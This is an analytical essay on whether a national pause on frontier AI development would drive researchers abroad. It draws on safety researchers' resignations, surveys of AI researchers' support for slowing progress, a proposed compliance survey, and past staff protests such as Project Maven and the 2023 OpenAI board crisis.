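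Researchers' trust in their employers may explain why they leave better than their level of concern does. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined partly because of the danger. They later lost confidence in the companies' leaders, who, by their account, listened carefully and promised changes that never came. If that is typical, two equally worried researchers could respond to a pause quite differently, depending on whether they trusted the government that imposed it and the companies that were supposed to observe it.

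Unconcerned researchers also differ in how much reason a pause would give them to leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent critics of the focus on extinction, think artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) is still decades away. Someone who believes this might find a two-year halt foolish and annoying, but would have little reason to emigrate over it. Researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years and think it will turn out well would have the strongest reason to leave. They are only some of the unconcerned, and many others who expect powerful AI that soon are frightened.

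Who leaves could also depend mostly on visas, pay, family and country of origin, and little on concern. If all 68 leavers in the example moved for such reasons, about 27 of them would be concerned, the same proportion as in the original workforce, and the concerned share at the 20% destination would rise to 20.7%. If only half did, 26% of all the leavers would be concerned, still enough to raise the destination's share slightly. The argument's last step can therefore fail even if less worried researchers are more likely to leave, as long as enough others move for unrelated reasons.

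If AI researchers of the most mobile age or origin were also unusually worried or unusually relaxed about risk, those who left could differ in their views from those who stayed, even if worry didn't affect the decision to move. To detect this, a study would have to survey researchers about risk and then track where the same people went, because a count of those who left doesn't record their views.

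Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression, but if it is right, and if concern does keep people at home, the researchers with the most valuable knowledge would be the least likely to take it abroad. Those who left would then be less careful than average, but also less useful to their new employers.

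### Whether worried researchers would move to gain influence

A worried researcher might also move abroad to make a less careful developer safer. People already make similar choices between employers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a large charitable funder, where he had led research on how much is at stake in advanced AI, for a company that builds it. His new job was to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it.

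A small number of such people would change the result in the example. If another 20 of the 400 concerned researchers left to have some influence, 28 of the 88 leavers (32%) would be concerned. At the destination where 20% of researchers were already concerned, that share would rise slightly.

However, Carlsmith joined Anthropic, which has an unusual reputation for caution, and he didn't have to change country. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI since 2023, also chose Anthropic in May 2026, then resigned four months later. It would take a different sort of commitment to move abroad and join a developer that seemed careless, perhaps working in a foreign language, while the government at home treated the work as a threat.

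A newcomer might also achieve little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Goldman that the majority and the incentives at a company shape what its staff consider reasonable. He described people who focused on AGI safety as "increasingly marginalized", even though OpenAI's founding charter promised to benefit all of humanity. A foreigner who arrived to argue for caution would probably have less standing than those people did, and would meanwhile be helping with the training runs.

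The same pressure makes careless newcomers less likely to lower standards at a careful developer. If staff mostly adopt the views around them, 68 arrivals among 2,000 people would gradually come to think like their colleagues. The existing leadership's attitudes would then matter more than the newcomers'.

### Attitudes to risk in the likely destinations

Critics of an American pause are most concerned about researchers moving to China. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September 2026 the Chinese government dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that such behavior would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

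Chinese officials' objections are poor evidence that they are unconcerned about AI itself. They were responding to an essay in which Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world, and any government would object to that. Guo assumed in the complaint that global governance of AI was worth protecting. President Trump rejected a slowdown at about the same time, but that doesn't show that researchers in San Francisco are unworried about catastrophe.

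Other evidence suggests that some senior scientists and officials in China are concerned. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Andrew Yao, one of the country's most eminent computer scientists, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other Western researchers in signing a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control. A Chinese government framework on AI safety, published that September, lists loss of human control among the risks. Neither document shows what the engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot think, or whether they could delay a training run if they were worried.

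Outside observers also disagree about how much China values AI safety. Belrose expected countries that didn't pause to be less safety-conscious, and noted that the Chinese public is among the most optimistic about AI. But a country can be optimistic about a technology's benefits and still regulate it strictly. A participant in another forum discussion, who had taught at a Chinese university, thought that the Chinese government and people were somewhat more likely than Americans to value alignment. That was a personal impression, but there is often little more evidence for the opposite assumption.

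Even less is known about other possible destinations. France and the Gulf states have worked hard to attract AI companies, which shows that they want the investment but is little evidence of how their researchers view catastrophic risk. So for most destinations, it isn't clear whether the relevant starting point is nearer 5% or 20%, a difference that was enough to reverse the result in the example.

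### The worried researchers who have already quit

There is better evidence for the opposite pattern. Even without a pause, worried researchers have been leaving frontier developers, while others have stayed to build the next models.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's "superalignment" team, both resigned that May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who left, but suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

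Kokotajlo gave no departure rate for the rest of the company, so the loss of nearly half the safety staff may not indicate strong selection. If a third of the people who trained models had also left for better offers, safety staff would look only somewhat more likely to leave. Reorganizations may also have contributed to the departures. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader resigned, and a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

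Some of the worried researchers who left OpenAI continued frontier work elsewhere. Leike and the cofounder John Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and their company is now one of the strongest AI developers. Worried researchers who leave an employer can therefore speed up AI development elsewhere, which weakens the assumption that worry makes researchers unwilling to continue.

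The resignations of 2026 had mixed motives too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, for varying reasons. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". The motives of the eight people in the New York Magazine interviews included objections to military work and a belief that they could study unemployment better from outside.

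Coxon's resignation in September is more relevant to a pause than most resignations, because he worked on pretraining, which a pause would forbid. He accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes for civilization, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At least one capabilities researcher, then, was concerned enough to give up a large financial reward for continuing legal work. Someone like that would be very unlikely to emigrate to evade a ban.

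Coxon also wanted other researchers to act, though not necessarily by quitting. He asked them to "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, the technology reporter Ian Krietzberg pointed out that Coxon had disclosed no specific wrongdoing by either company. That criticism matters more for judging the companies than for judging how a worried researcher behaves.

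David Robinson left OpenAI over the way it managed risk, and his departure became public in October. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he wanted frontier developers to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing what went wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it continues to improve its safety measures. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, introduced Robinson to radio listeners as the latest of several people in the industry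 to quit over safety.

The number of public resignations is an unreliable guide to the number of private ones. 不懂经 notes that companies have sometimes made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned, so some worried people probably left quietly. On the other hand, newspapers have little reason to report that an engineer without such worries has changed jobs. Not all departures of safety staff were voluntary, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that fall.

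### Bengio's call to leave and the reasons for staying

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked employees worried about safety to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main aim of releasing the next model. He admitted he had once played down the risks because he loved his research. He also granted that there were "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders.

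Bengio invited some researchers to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. An American researcher who accepted would be moving abroad out of concern about AI rather than a lack of it.

Some worried researchers have taken a similar route within the United States. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the nonprofit METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that the public can't judge the danger while only the companies can see the most advanced work. He thinks even holding AI progress at its present speed could be a success.

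Benton also says that many of his former colleagues stay because they believe that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", even though they think continuing may make them part of enormous harm. Here the selection argument gives worried people a reason to keep building AI. Bengio described similar reasoning among company leaders, telling Fortune (2026) in January that many of them shared his concerns but believed they had to remain at the frontier to do any good.

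Coxon gave a less flattering explanation in a Time interview that Bengio quotes. He saw an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own part of it safe. People who feel this way might be relieved if a government stopped the race for them. But those who stay because they think they are more careful than their replacements would have a harder decision under a national pause, since the most careful American developers would have stopped and only foreign ones would still be in the race.

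Some researchers justify working on frontier AI by arguing that a responsible company should build it first. Few of them would probably conclude that they should join a Chinese developer, because the argument is a reason to work for that company and not for its rivals. The argument would be much weaker under a pause that covered every frontier developer, because less careful competitors would have to stop too.

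Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, replied to Coxon by publicly confirming much of what he had written. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected similar warnings from other people who worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks's replies are a reason not to assume that everyone who remains is unconcerned. Resignations remove some worried people from a company, but so far many others have stayed, including some of its most senior staff.

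If large numbers followed Bengio's advice, that could change. If 100 of the 400 concerned researchers in the invented example had resigned before the pause, the share of concerned researchers would have fallen from 40% to 33%. With the same leaving rates, the pause would raise it to only 35% among those who stayed. The earlier resignations would have changed the workforce at home more than relocation did, and the companies would enter the pause with fewer of the employees most likely to report a colleague who secretly continued the paused work.

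## What surveys show about researchers' support for slowing AI

Surveys give a better idea than public resignations of how many AI researchers want the field to slow down, because they reach many more people, including those who would never write an open letter. But most surveys sample people who publish papers, and the staff who run training at a frontier developer may publish very little. The questions are also about AI's future and how to govern it, so the answers show what researchers think of a slowdown but are only weak evidence of what they would do under one.

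### How many researchers want slower progress

The largest survey with published details is now three years old. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

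| | Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred it | 4.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 15.6% |

About 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress and 38% preferred faster. They had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so they didn't need to worry about China catching up. The 35% is therefore closer to measuring support for a worldwide slowdown than for an American one.

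It is unclear which answer a supporter of a pause would have chosen. A five-year halt would go beyond "much slower", which fewer than one in twenty respondents wanted. But a one-year pause followed by progress at the usual speed would cut the five-year total by about a fifth, which many people would call "somewhat slower". The result is compatible with fairly wide support for a short pause in 2023, but not for an open-ended one.

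People worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues described the topic vaguely in their invitations and offered $50 for taking part. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. So campaigners probably didn't dominate the sample, but people's views on a subject they haven't considered at length can change quickly.

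Researchers have also had good reason to change their views since 2023. Respondents that year expected AI to take another 22 years to prove theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals, and AI systems can already do this. Those who were comfortable with the speed of AI development in 2023 were expecting much slower progress than has occurred.

Opinion may have shifted. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This result isn't directly comparable with the 35% from 2023, because the earlier question was about all AI progress, including the respondent's own work. Most AI researchers don't work at frontier developers, so they could favor stopping frontier work without giving up anything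 themselves. The new figure also combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop, and only the second group clearly supports a pause.

### Differences between groups of researchers

A pause would mainly affect people in industry, whose views may differ from those of academics. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field asked when "we should build AGI", defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Respondents could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

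Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Most of them came from the fellowship program in Cambridge that funded the survey. People in industry were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, without giving a unit. This must be a percentage, because the published breakdown by career (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others) fits a total of 86 people, with 14 in industry and eight in safety. The 36% would then be five people, and one more would have made it 43%. This sample is much too small to show how many industry researchers would oppose a slowdown.

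Across the sample, respondents who wanted AGI sooner tended to think that the catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could simply turn off an AI that behaved badly. This fits the first step of the selection argument, that less worried researchers are keener to continue. But wanting AGI soon is very different from being willing to emigrate to build it.

The industry respondents leaned towards agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 1.6 for safety researchers. But they were the group least inclined to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.9. Many of them might accept a transfer to safety research during a pause even if they thought the pause was a mistake.

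Field also tested whether arguments change minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly chosen short texts. Three were warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. A government that imposed a pause might struggle to win over its opponents by explaining its reasons, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test of that.

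Some of the best evidence about frontier staff comes from interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers and four had previously. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

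Staff at frontier developers said they regularly discussed this risk at work and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics were more skeptical, and one said that a university researcher who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Some frontier staff added that "deep believers" in powerful AI tend to leave universities for frontier companies. If so, surveys of published authors will underestimate how seriously frontier staff take the technology. These surveys could either overestimate or underestimate frontier staff's support for a pause, since deep believers may be terrified of the technology or impatient for it.

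Samuel Marks has the impression that concern rises with seniority at Anthropic, but this pattern may be specific to frontier companies, or to Anthropic. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of published authors found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

The evidence about researchers in China is limited and somewhat contradictory. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community told Field and colleagues that most people there doubt AI will rapidly improve itself. A professor from China described the companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. However, in the 2023 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Many of them may now work in America, and a person can expect very capable AI without expecting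 it to rapidly improve itself.

### Support for bans and other limits

People can want slower progress without wanting a government to enforce it. Researchers' views on bans are harder to find, and the clearest result concerns AI that could feel and perceive the world from a first-person point of view. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers about such systems in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They randomly sampled researchers who had published in 2022 at the same six venues that AI Impacts used. Of the 9,407 who received the email, 582 (6.2%) took part.

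Most of the researchers (66%) disagreed with an outright government ban on AI with subjective experience. They were almost evenly split on whether governments should regulate such AI immediately (41% in favor, 40% against), but 78% disagreed that governments should never regulate it. The American public was more willing to restrict it. In a parallel survey of 825 adults, 41% disagreed with a ban and 31% agreed, and 66% wanted immediate regulation.

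These results are only a limited guide to how researchers would view a pause. A ban on conscious machines would presumably protect the machines as well as people, and a researcher who feared losing control of AI might see no point in it. Still, the results show that researchers who accept a role for government can reject a ban. Most respondents also opposed voluntary abstention. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether developers should choose never to build such systems, 59% disagreed and 17% agreed. Many apparently thought the technology should remain an option.

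In the interviews, Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. These are closer to the kind of rule a pause would involve. Opinion was divided, and even supporters saw problems. An exact limit, such as a score on a test, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. A researcher at a frontier developer thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Others thought enforcing a limit might require unjustifiable surveillance, or that governments would set it too early and prevent useful work.

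Most of these objections are about whether a rule would work. A researcher who opposes red lines because they are badly designed might obey better ones, but might also expect competitors to cheat, which could become a reason to ignore the law. Three interviewees listed employees changing jobs as one way secrets would leak from a developer.

According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favored transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, many of them without being asked directly. A person can want both reporting and fixed limits, so these findings are compatible. But support for transparency is weak evidence of support for a pause, because a pause would stop part of researchers' work, while a reporting rule would only add some paperwork.

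Staff petitions have a similar limitation. According to Fortune (2026), Pacing the Frontier asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI in case that became necessary. Someone could therefore sign it and still oppose using those tools now. Petitions also don't record how many people read them and declined to sign.

### Trust in whoever orders the pause

Support for a pause could depend on who imposes it. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how much they trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public interest. They received 524 replies, a response rate of 17% to 20% depending on how one counts the invitations, and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organizations, moderate trust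 in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

Trust in the government matters to compliance partly because researchers can't check most of the reasons for a pause themselves. The evidence that a model is dangerous may be secret or belong to another company. Researchers who trust the government will assume that it has good grounds and is applying the same rule to everyone. Those who don't may suspect that the pause protects a favored company, or that the military is secretly continuing the same research. They would then see obeying as giving up their work for nothing, and their main reason to comply would be fear of punishment. That fear is a weak deterrent when offenses are hard to detect, such as advising a foreign team remotely.

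Based on these results, researchers would find an international scientific body more persuasive than a defense ministry in judging when to stop and restart development. Exempting military projects could be especially damaging, because researchers would have to stop their work while an institution that few of them trusted continued its own. But the low trust in Chinese companies suggests that many researchers would be reluctant to join one, even if they resented the pause at home.

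The survey dates from 2019, before Anthropic or DeepSeek existed, and trust can change with a government or a scandal. Respondents were also judging whether organizations would act in the public interest, and people can distrust an institution and still obey it, as many do with the tax authorities.

### Why support and obedience are different

Predicting compliance from these surveys means inferring support for slowing down from belief in risk, then support for a law, and finally willingness to obey it. At each step, some people who hold the earlier view don't hold the next, and others hold the next without the earlier one.

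Many researchers see a serious risk from AI but don't favor slowing it down. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Only 35% preferred slower progress, so at the higher figure, at least 16% of respondents saw that much danger but didn't prefer slowing down. Similarly, 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more, and at least half of them didn't choose slower progress.

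Optimism explains part of this. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad, and nearly half of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may think that delay would also do harm. Despair can have the same effect. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, a post about an earlier survey of 355 researchers, Grace (2017) pointed out that people who expect an extremely bad outcome may think the situation is hopeless and so not support safety research. They could see a pause as equally futile.

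Researchers may also want slower progress for reasons unrelated to extinction. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Someone worried about authoritarian control might like slower progress but dislike giving a government new powers to inspect research. Others might want companies to slow down by agreement instead.

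Surveys provide the least evidence about the final step, from supporting a law to obeying it, which matters most here. Opponents of a pause might obey it because their employer has shut down the training run and they like living in California, while supporters might break it, for instance to make a careless developer abroad safer. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey answers may not show how likely people are to act on their beliefs, or how much an issue matters to them compared with the rest of their lives.

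Support for a pause may reveal little about compliance. Suppose a pause covers 5,000 people, and that 1% of its supporters and 4% of its opponents would continue the forbidden work. These rates are invented. If 40% of the workforce supported the pause, 140 people would break it. If 60% did, 110 would, so a large shift in opinion would prevent only 30 violations. If support stayed at 60% but the rate among opponents doubled to 8%, 190 people would break it. Surveys have roughly measured support, but they have never measured how many opponents would violate a pause.

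### The missing question about compliance

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether they would obey a pause. Zhang and colleagues asked their 2019 sample about moving to other countries, but not about moving to escape a ban. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying researchers who develop frontier systems, which would at least reach the right people.

A participant in an online forum discussion has suggested asking Anthropic's staff whether they would stop work for two years on full pay. The question specifies a length of time and separates attachment to the work from the need for a salary. If many people refused even on those terms, that would be strong evidence that a pause would meet resistance. If nearly everyone accepted, we would learn less, because two years of paid leave is attractive even to someone who thinks the pause is foolish.

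The suggestion also doesn't specify who would order the halt or whether competitors would stop too. Given Anthropic's reputation for caution, its staff might be more willing to stop than staff at other developers. They might also give guarded answers if their employer ran the survey. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't distinguish someone who would refuse to stop from someone who would stop frontier training but want to keep doing safety research, which a pause would allow.

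A better question would describe the law and offer the responses that are actually open to a researcher. For example:

> Suppose Congress bans the training of AI models more capable than today's best for two years, starting next month. You can still legally work on safety, products and existing models, and your employer will keep paying your full salary. China does not join the ban. What is the chance that you would spend most of your working time during those two years on each of the following? Your answers should add up to 100%.
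>
> - AI work that the ban permits
> - Work outside AI, or time off
> - Helping a team abroad with banned work, without moving
> - Banned work in another country, after moving there alone
> - Banned work in another country, after moving with colleagues or an employer
> - Banned work in the United States
> - Something else

Asking researchers how likely they are to move captures those who are unsure. If ten researchers each have a 10% chance of moving, one will move on average, but all ten would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. The survey should also vary the conditions at random. Half of the respondents could read that China joins the ban, and a separately chosen half could read that their employer stops paying them, which would make four versions. Comparing the answers would show whether foreign competition or money matters more. A related test would be a public pledge in which staff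 promise to stop if enough others do.

Small differences in wording can greatly change survey answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two questions mean almost the same thing, but the forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Similarly, many more researchers might say they would comply with a pause if asked about "obeying the law" than if asked about "giving up your research", so a careful survey would try both wordings.

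Few people will admit to planning a crime, even anonymously, so a survey could instead ask respondents how many of the ten colleagues they know best would move abroad to continue their research during a pause. Respondents have less reason to lie about others, and some will have heard colleagues discuss it. Some evidence suggests their answers could be useful. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers to guess their own group's forecasts, and in one version of the question the guesses were accurate. However, several respondents could count the same outspoken colleague, making one potential leaver look like many.

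The hardest problem is that the researchers who would leave may be too few for a survey to count accurately. If 10 of 500 frontier researchers surveyed (2%) were set on leaving, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%, even if the sample were perfectly random. In a workforce of 5,000, that is 50 to 180 people. Careless answers would add to the error. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey of the public, 12 of 838 people (1.4%) failed a simple attention check, and a similar share of careless respondents could hide a group of leavers that small or make one appear where none exists. People planning to leave might also be the least willing to answer.

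A survey could therefore show with some confidence whether most researchers would comply and which conditions would change their minds, but it would give only a rough count of those who wouldn't comply. An outside group could use Anthropic's delay to check on a small scale whether such answers match behavior. It could ask the staff the company moved to safety work whether they expect to stay in that work, then record how many return to capabilities research, resign or join a competitor.

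## How AI staff have protested, from Project Maven to 2026

Staff protests are better evidence than surveys of what AI researchers do when something is at stake. Answering a survey carries no risk, while signing a letter against an employer carries some and resigning carries much more. AI workers have protested several times since 2018, usually about military contracts. These protests give some idea of how many objectors go further than signing a letter, and of what happens when a whole workforce threatens to leave together. None of them was a response to a government order to stop developing AI.

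### Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to speed up intelligence work with machine learning, starting with software that could find people and objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology under a contract worth roughly $9 million. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin, heard about Maven late that year, when a colleague told her that her team would have to help build data centers for classified information. She told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that she thought executives' real goal was to win JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth about $10 billion.

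Most of Google's staff learned about Maven in late February 2018. According to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it in an internal blog post, and many colleagues feared that the military would use the software to choose people to kill. By April 4, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the signers included dozens of senior engineers.

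Google's executives defended the project and held debates with speakers on both sides. In May, Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations. The signers wanted Google to cancel the contract and rule out future military work. Some of those resigning complained that executives had become less open with staff and less interested in their objections.

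Two weeks later, Google announced that it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. It kept working on the project until then, the Arms Control Association noted. In June 2018 Google also published a set of AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed that promise from its website in February 2025, according to the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

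About 5% of Google's roughly 80,000 employees signed the petition, and there was about one resignation for every 330 signatures. The true resignation rate could be somewhat higher, because Gizmodo's count wouldn't include people who left quietly in the following months. Fong-Jones left for a startup early the next year. But some of the dozen had other reasons to leave. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April after more than six years, told Business Insider that he had considered leaving long before Maven, partly because Google had sponsored a conservative political conference.

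Nobody appears to have tracked where all the employees who resigned went. Laura Nolan was still working as a software engineer in Dublin in 2022, and had become a volunteer for Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for which she argued against autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Her resignation was probably not among the dozen Gizmodo reported, because her final reason for leaving was Google's AI principles, which she thought still allowed a great deal of surveillance work. Meredith Whittaker, a research leader who helped organize the protest, later left Google too and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Both found work they considered better for society without having to emigrate.

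Google didn't explain its decision, and it isn't clear how much the resignations influenced it. Business Insider pointed out that a company of Google's size could easily manage without a dozen people. Leaked documents and bad publicity may have mattered more. Breisacher concluded that tech employees "have the power to collectively demand things".

That power did not extend beyond Google. Palantir, a defense software company, took over the work, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the spending limit on its Maven contract to $1.3 billion. The military used the system in its 2026 war with Iran, in which it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Google had also claimed that it was only supplying open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used without Google's help. People who expect a national pause to fail similarly predict that someone less reluctant will take over the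 work. But the Pentagon was a rich customer determined to continue Maven, whereas a government that imposed a pause would be trying to stop the work, at least at home.

### The threat to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft

OpenAI's staff went much further in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, quit that day. By Monday, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. OpenAI's employees then wrote to the board that they "may choose to" resign and join the group unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down themselves. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Altman was back within five days, and the staff never had to carry out the threat.

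Moving to Microsoft would have been unusually easy for OpenAI's employees. Microsoft had promised them all jobs and offered to match their pay. They would have kept their colleagues and their boss, and they already trained their models in Microsoft's data centers. They could have stayed in San Francisco, and the move was legal. They also had a financial reason to sign, because a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed if Altman had stayed away.

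The 90% is therefore the share of staff who threatened to leave, and fewer would probably have gone. A threat to leave works best when everybody makes it, so even people who hoped to stay had a reason to sign. Some employees later told reporters that they hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft and had felt pressure to sign. Still, Pachocki and the others who quit on the first night did so before Microsoft had offered anyone a job.

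A foreign developer that wanted to recruit a whole American team during a pause would have to match much of Microsoft's offer. Money would be the easiest part to match, but the developer would also need visas for hundreds of people and their families, a large supply of advanced chips and a way around American export controls. Microsoft put its offer together over a weekend partly because it didn't need anyone's permission.

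The episode also casts doubt on predictions that treat each researcher's decision as separate. If 5,000 people each have a 2% chance of leaving and decide independently, the number who leave will almost always be between 80 and 120. If they instead decide as 50 teams of 100, and each team has a 2% chance of leaving together, the average is still 100 people, but there is a 36% chance that nobody leaves and a 26% chance that at least 200 do. A complete team would also be far more useful to a foreign developer than the same number of strangers.

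Loyalty to colleagues could just as easily keep people at home. OpenAI's staff followed a leader they liked, and most company leaders would probably obey a pause and ask their staff to do the same. The danger would be an admired leader who moved abroad, found a sponsor with chips and invited everyone else to follow.

### Staff action over military contracts in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

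Anthropic's staff had little reason to protest, since their employer was already refusing the Pentagon's demands, so the most visible action came from employees of its competitors. More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's limits but then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

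Google's staff had less success. In April, more than 600 of them asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). About 1,000 eventually signed, a quarter of the Maven total, although Google had grown much larger since then. Google went ahead with the Pentagon deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its terms "shameful".

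Former and current employees gave Beatrice Nolan several explanations for the weaker protest. Layoffs have made tech workers more cautious, and managers hope that AI will replace some engineers. Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organizing harder. By 2026, several competitors had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would achieve little, and the treatment of Anthropic showed how refusing might harm a company.

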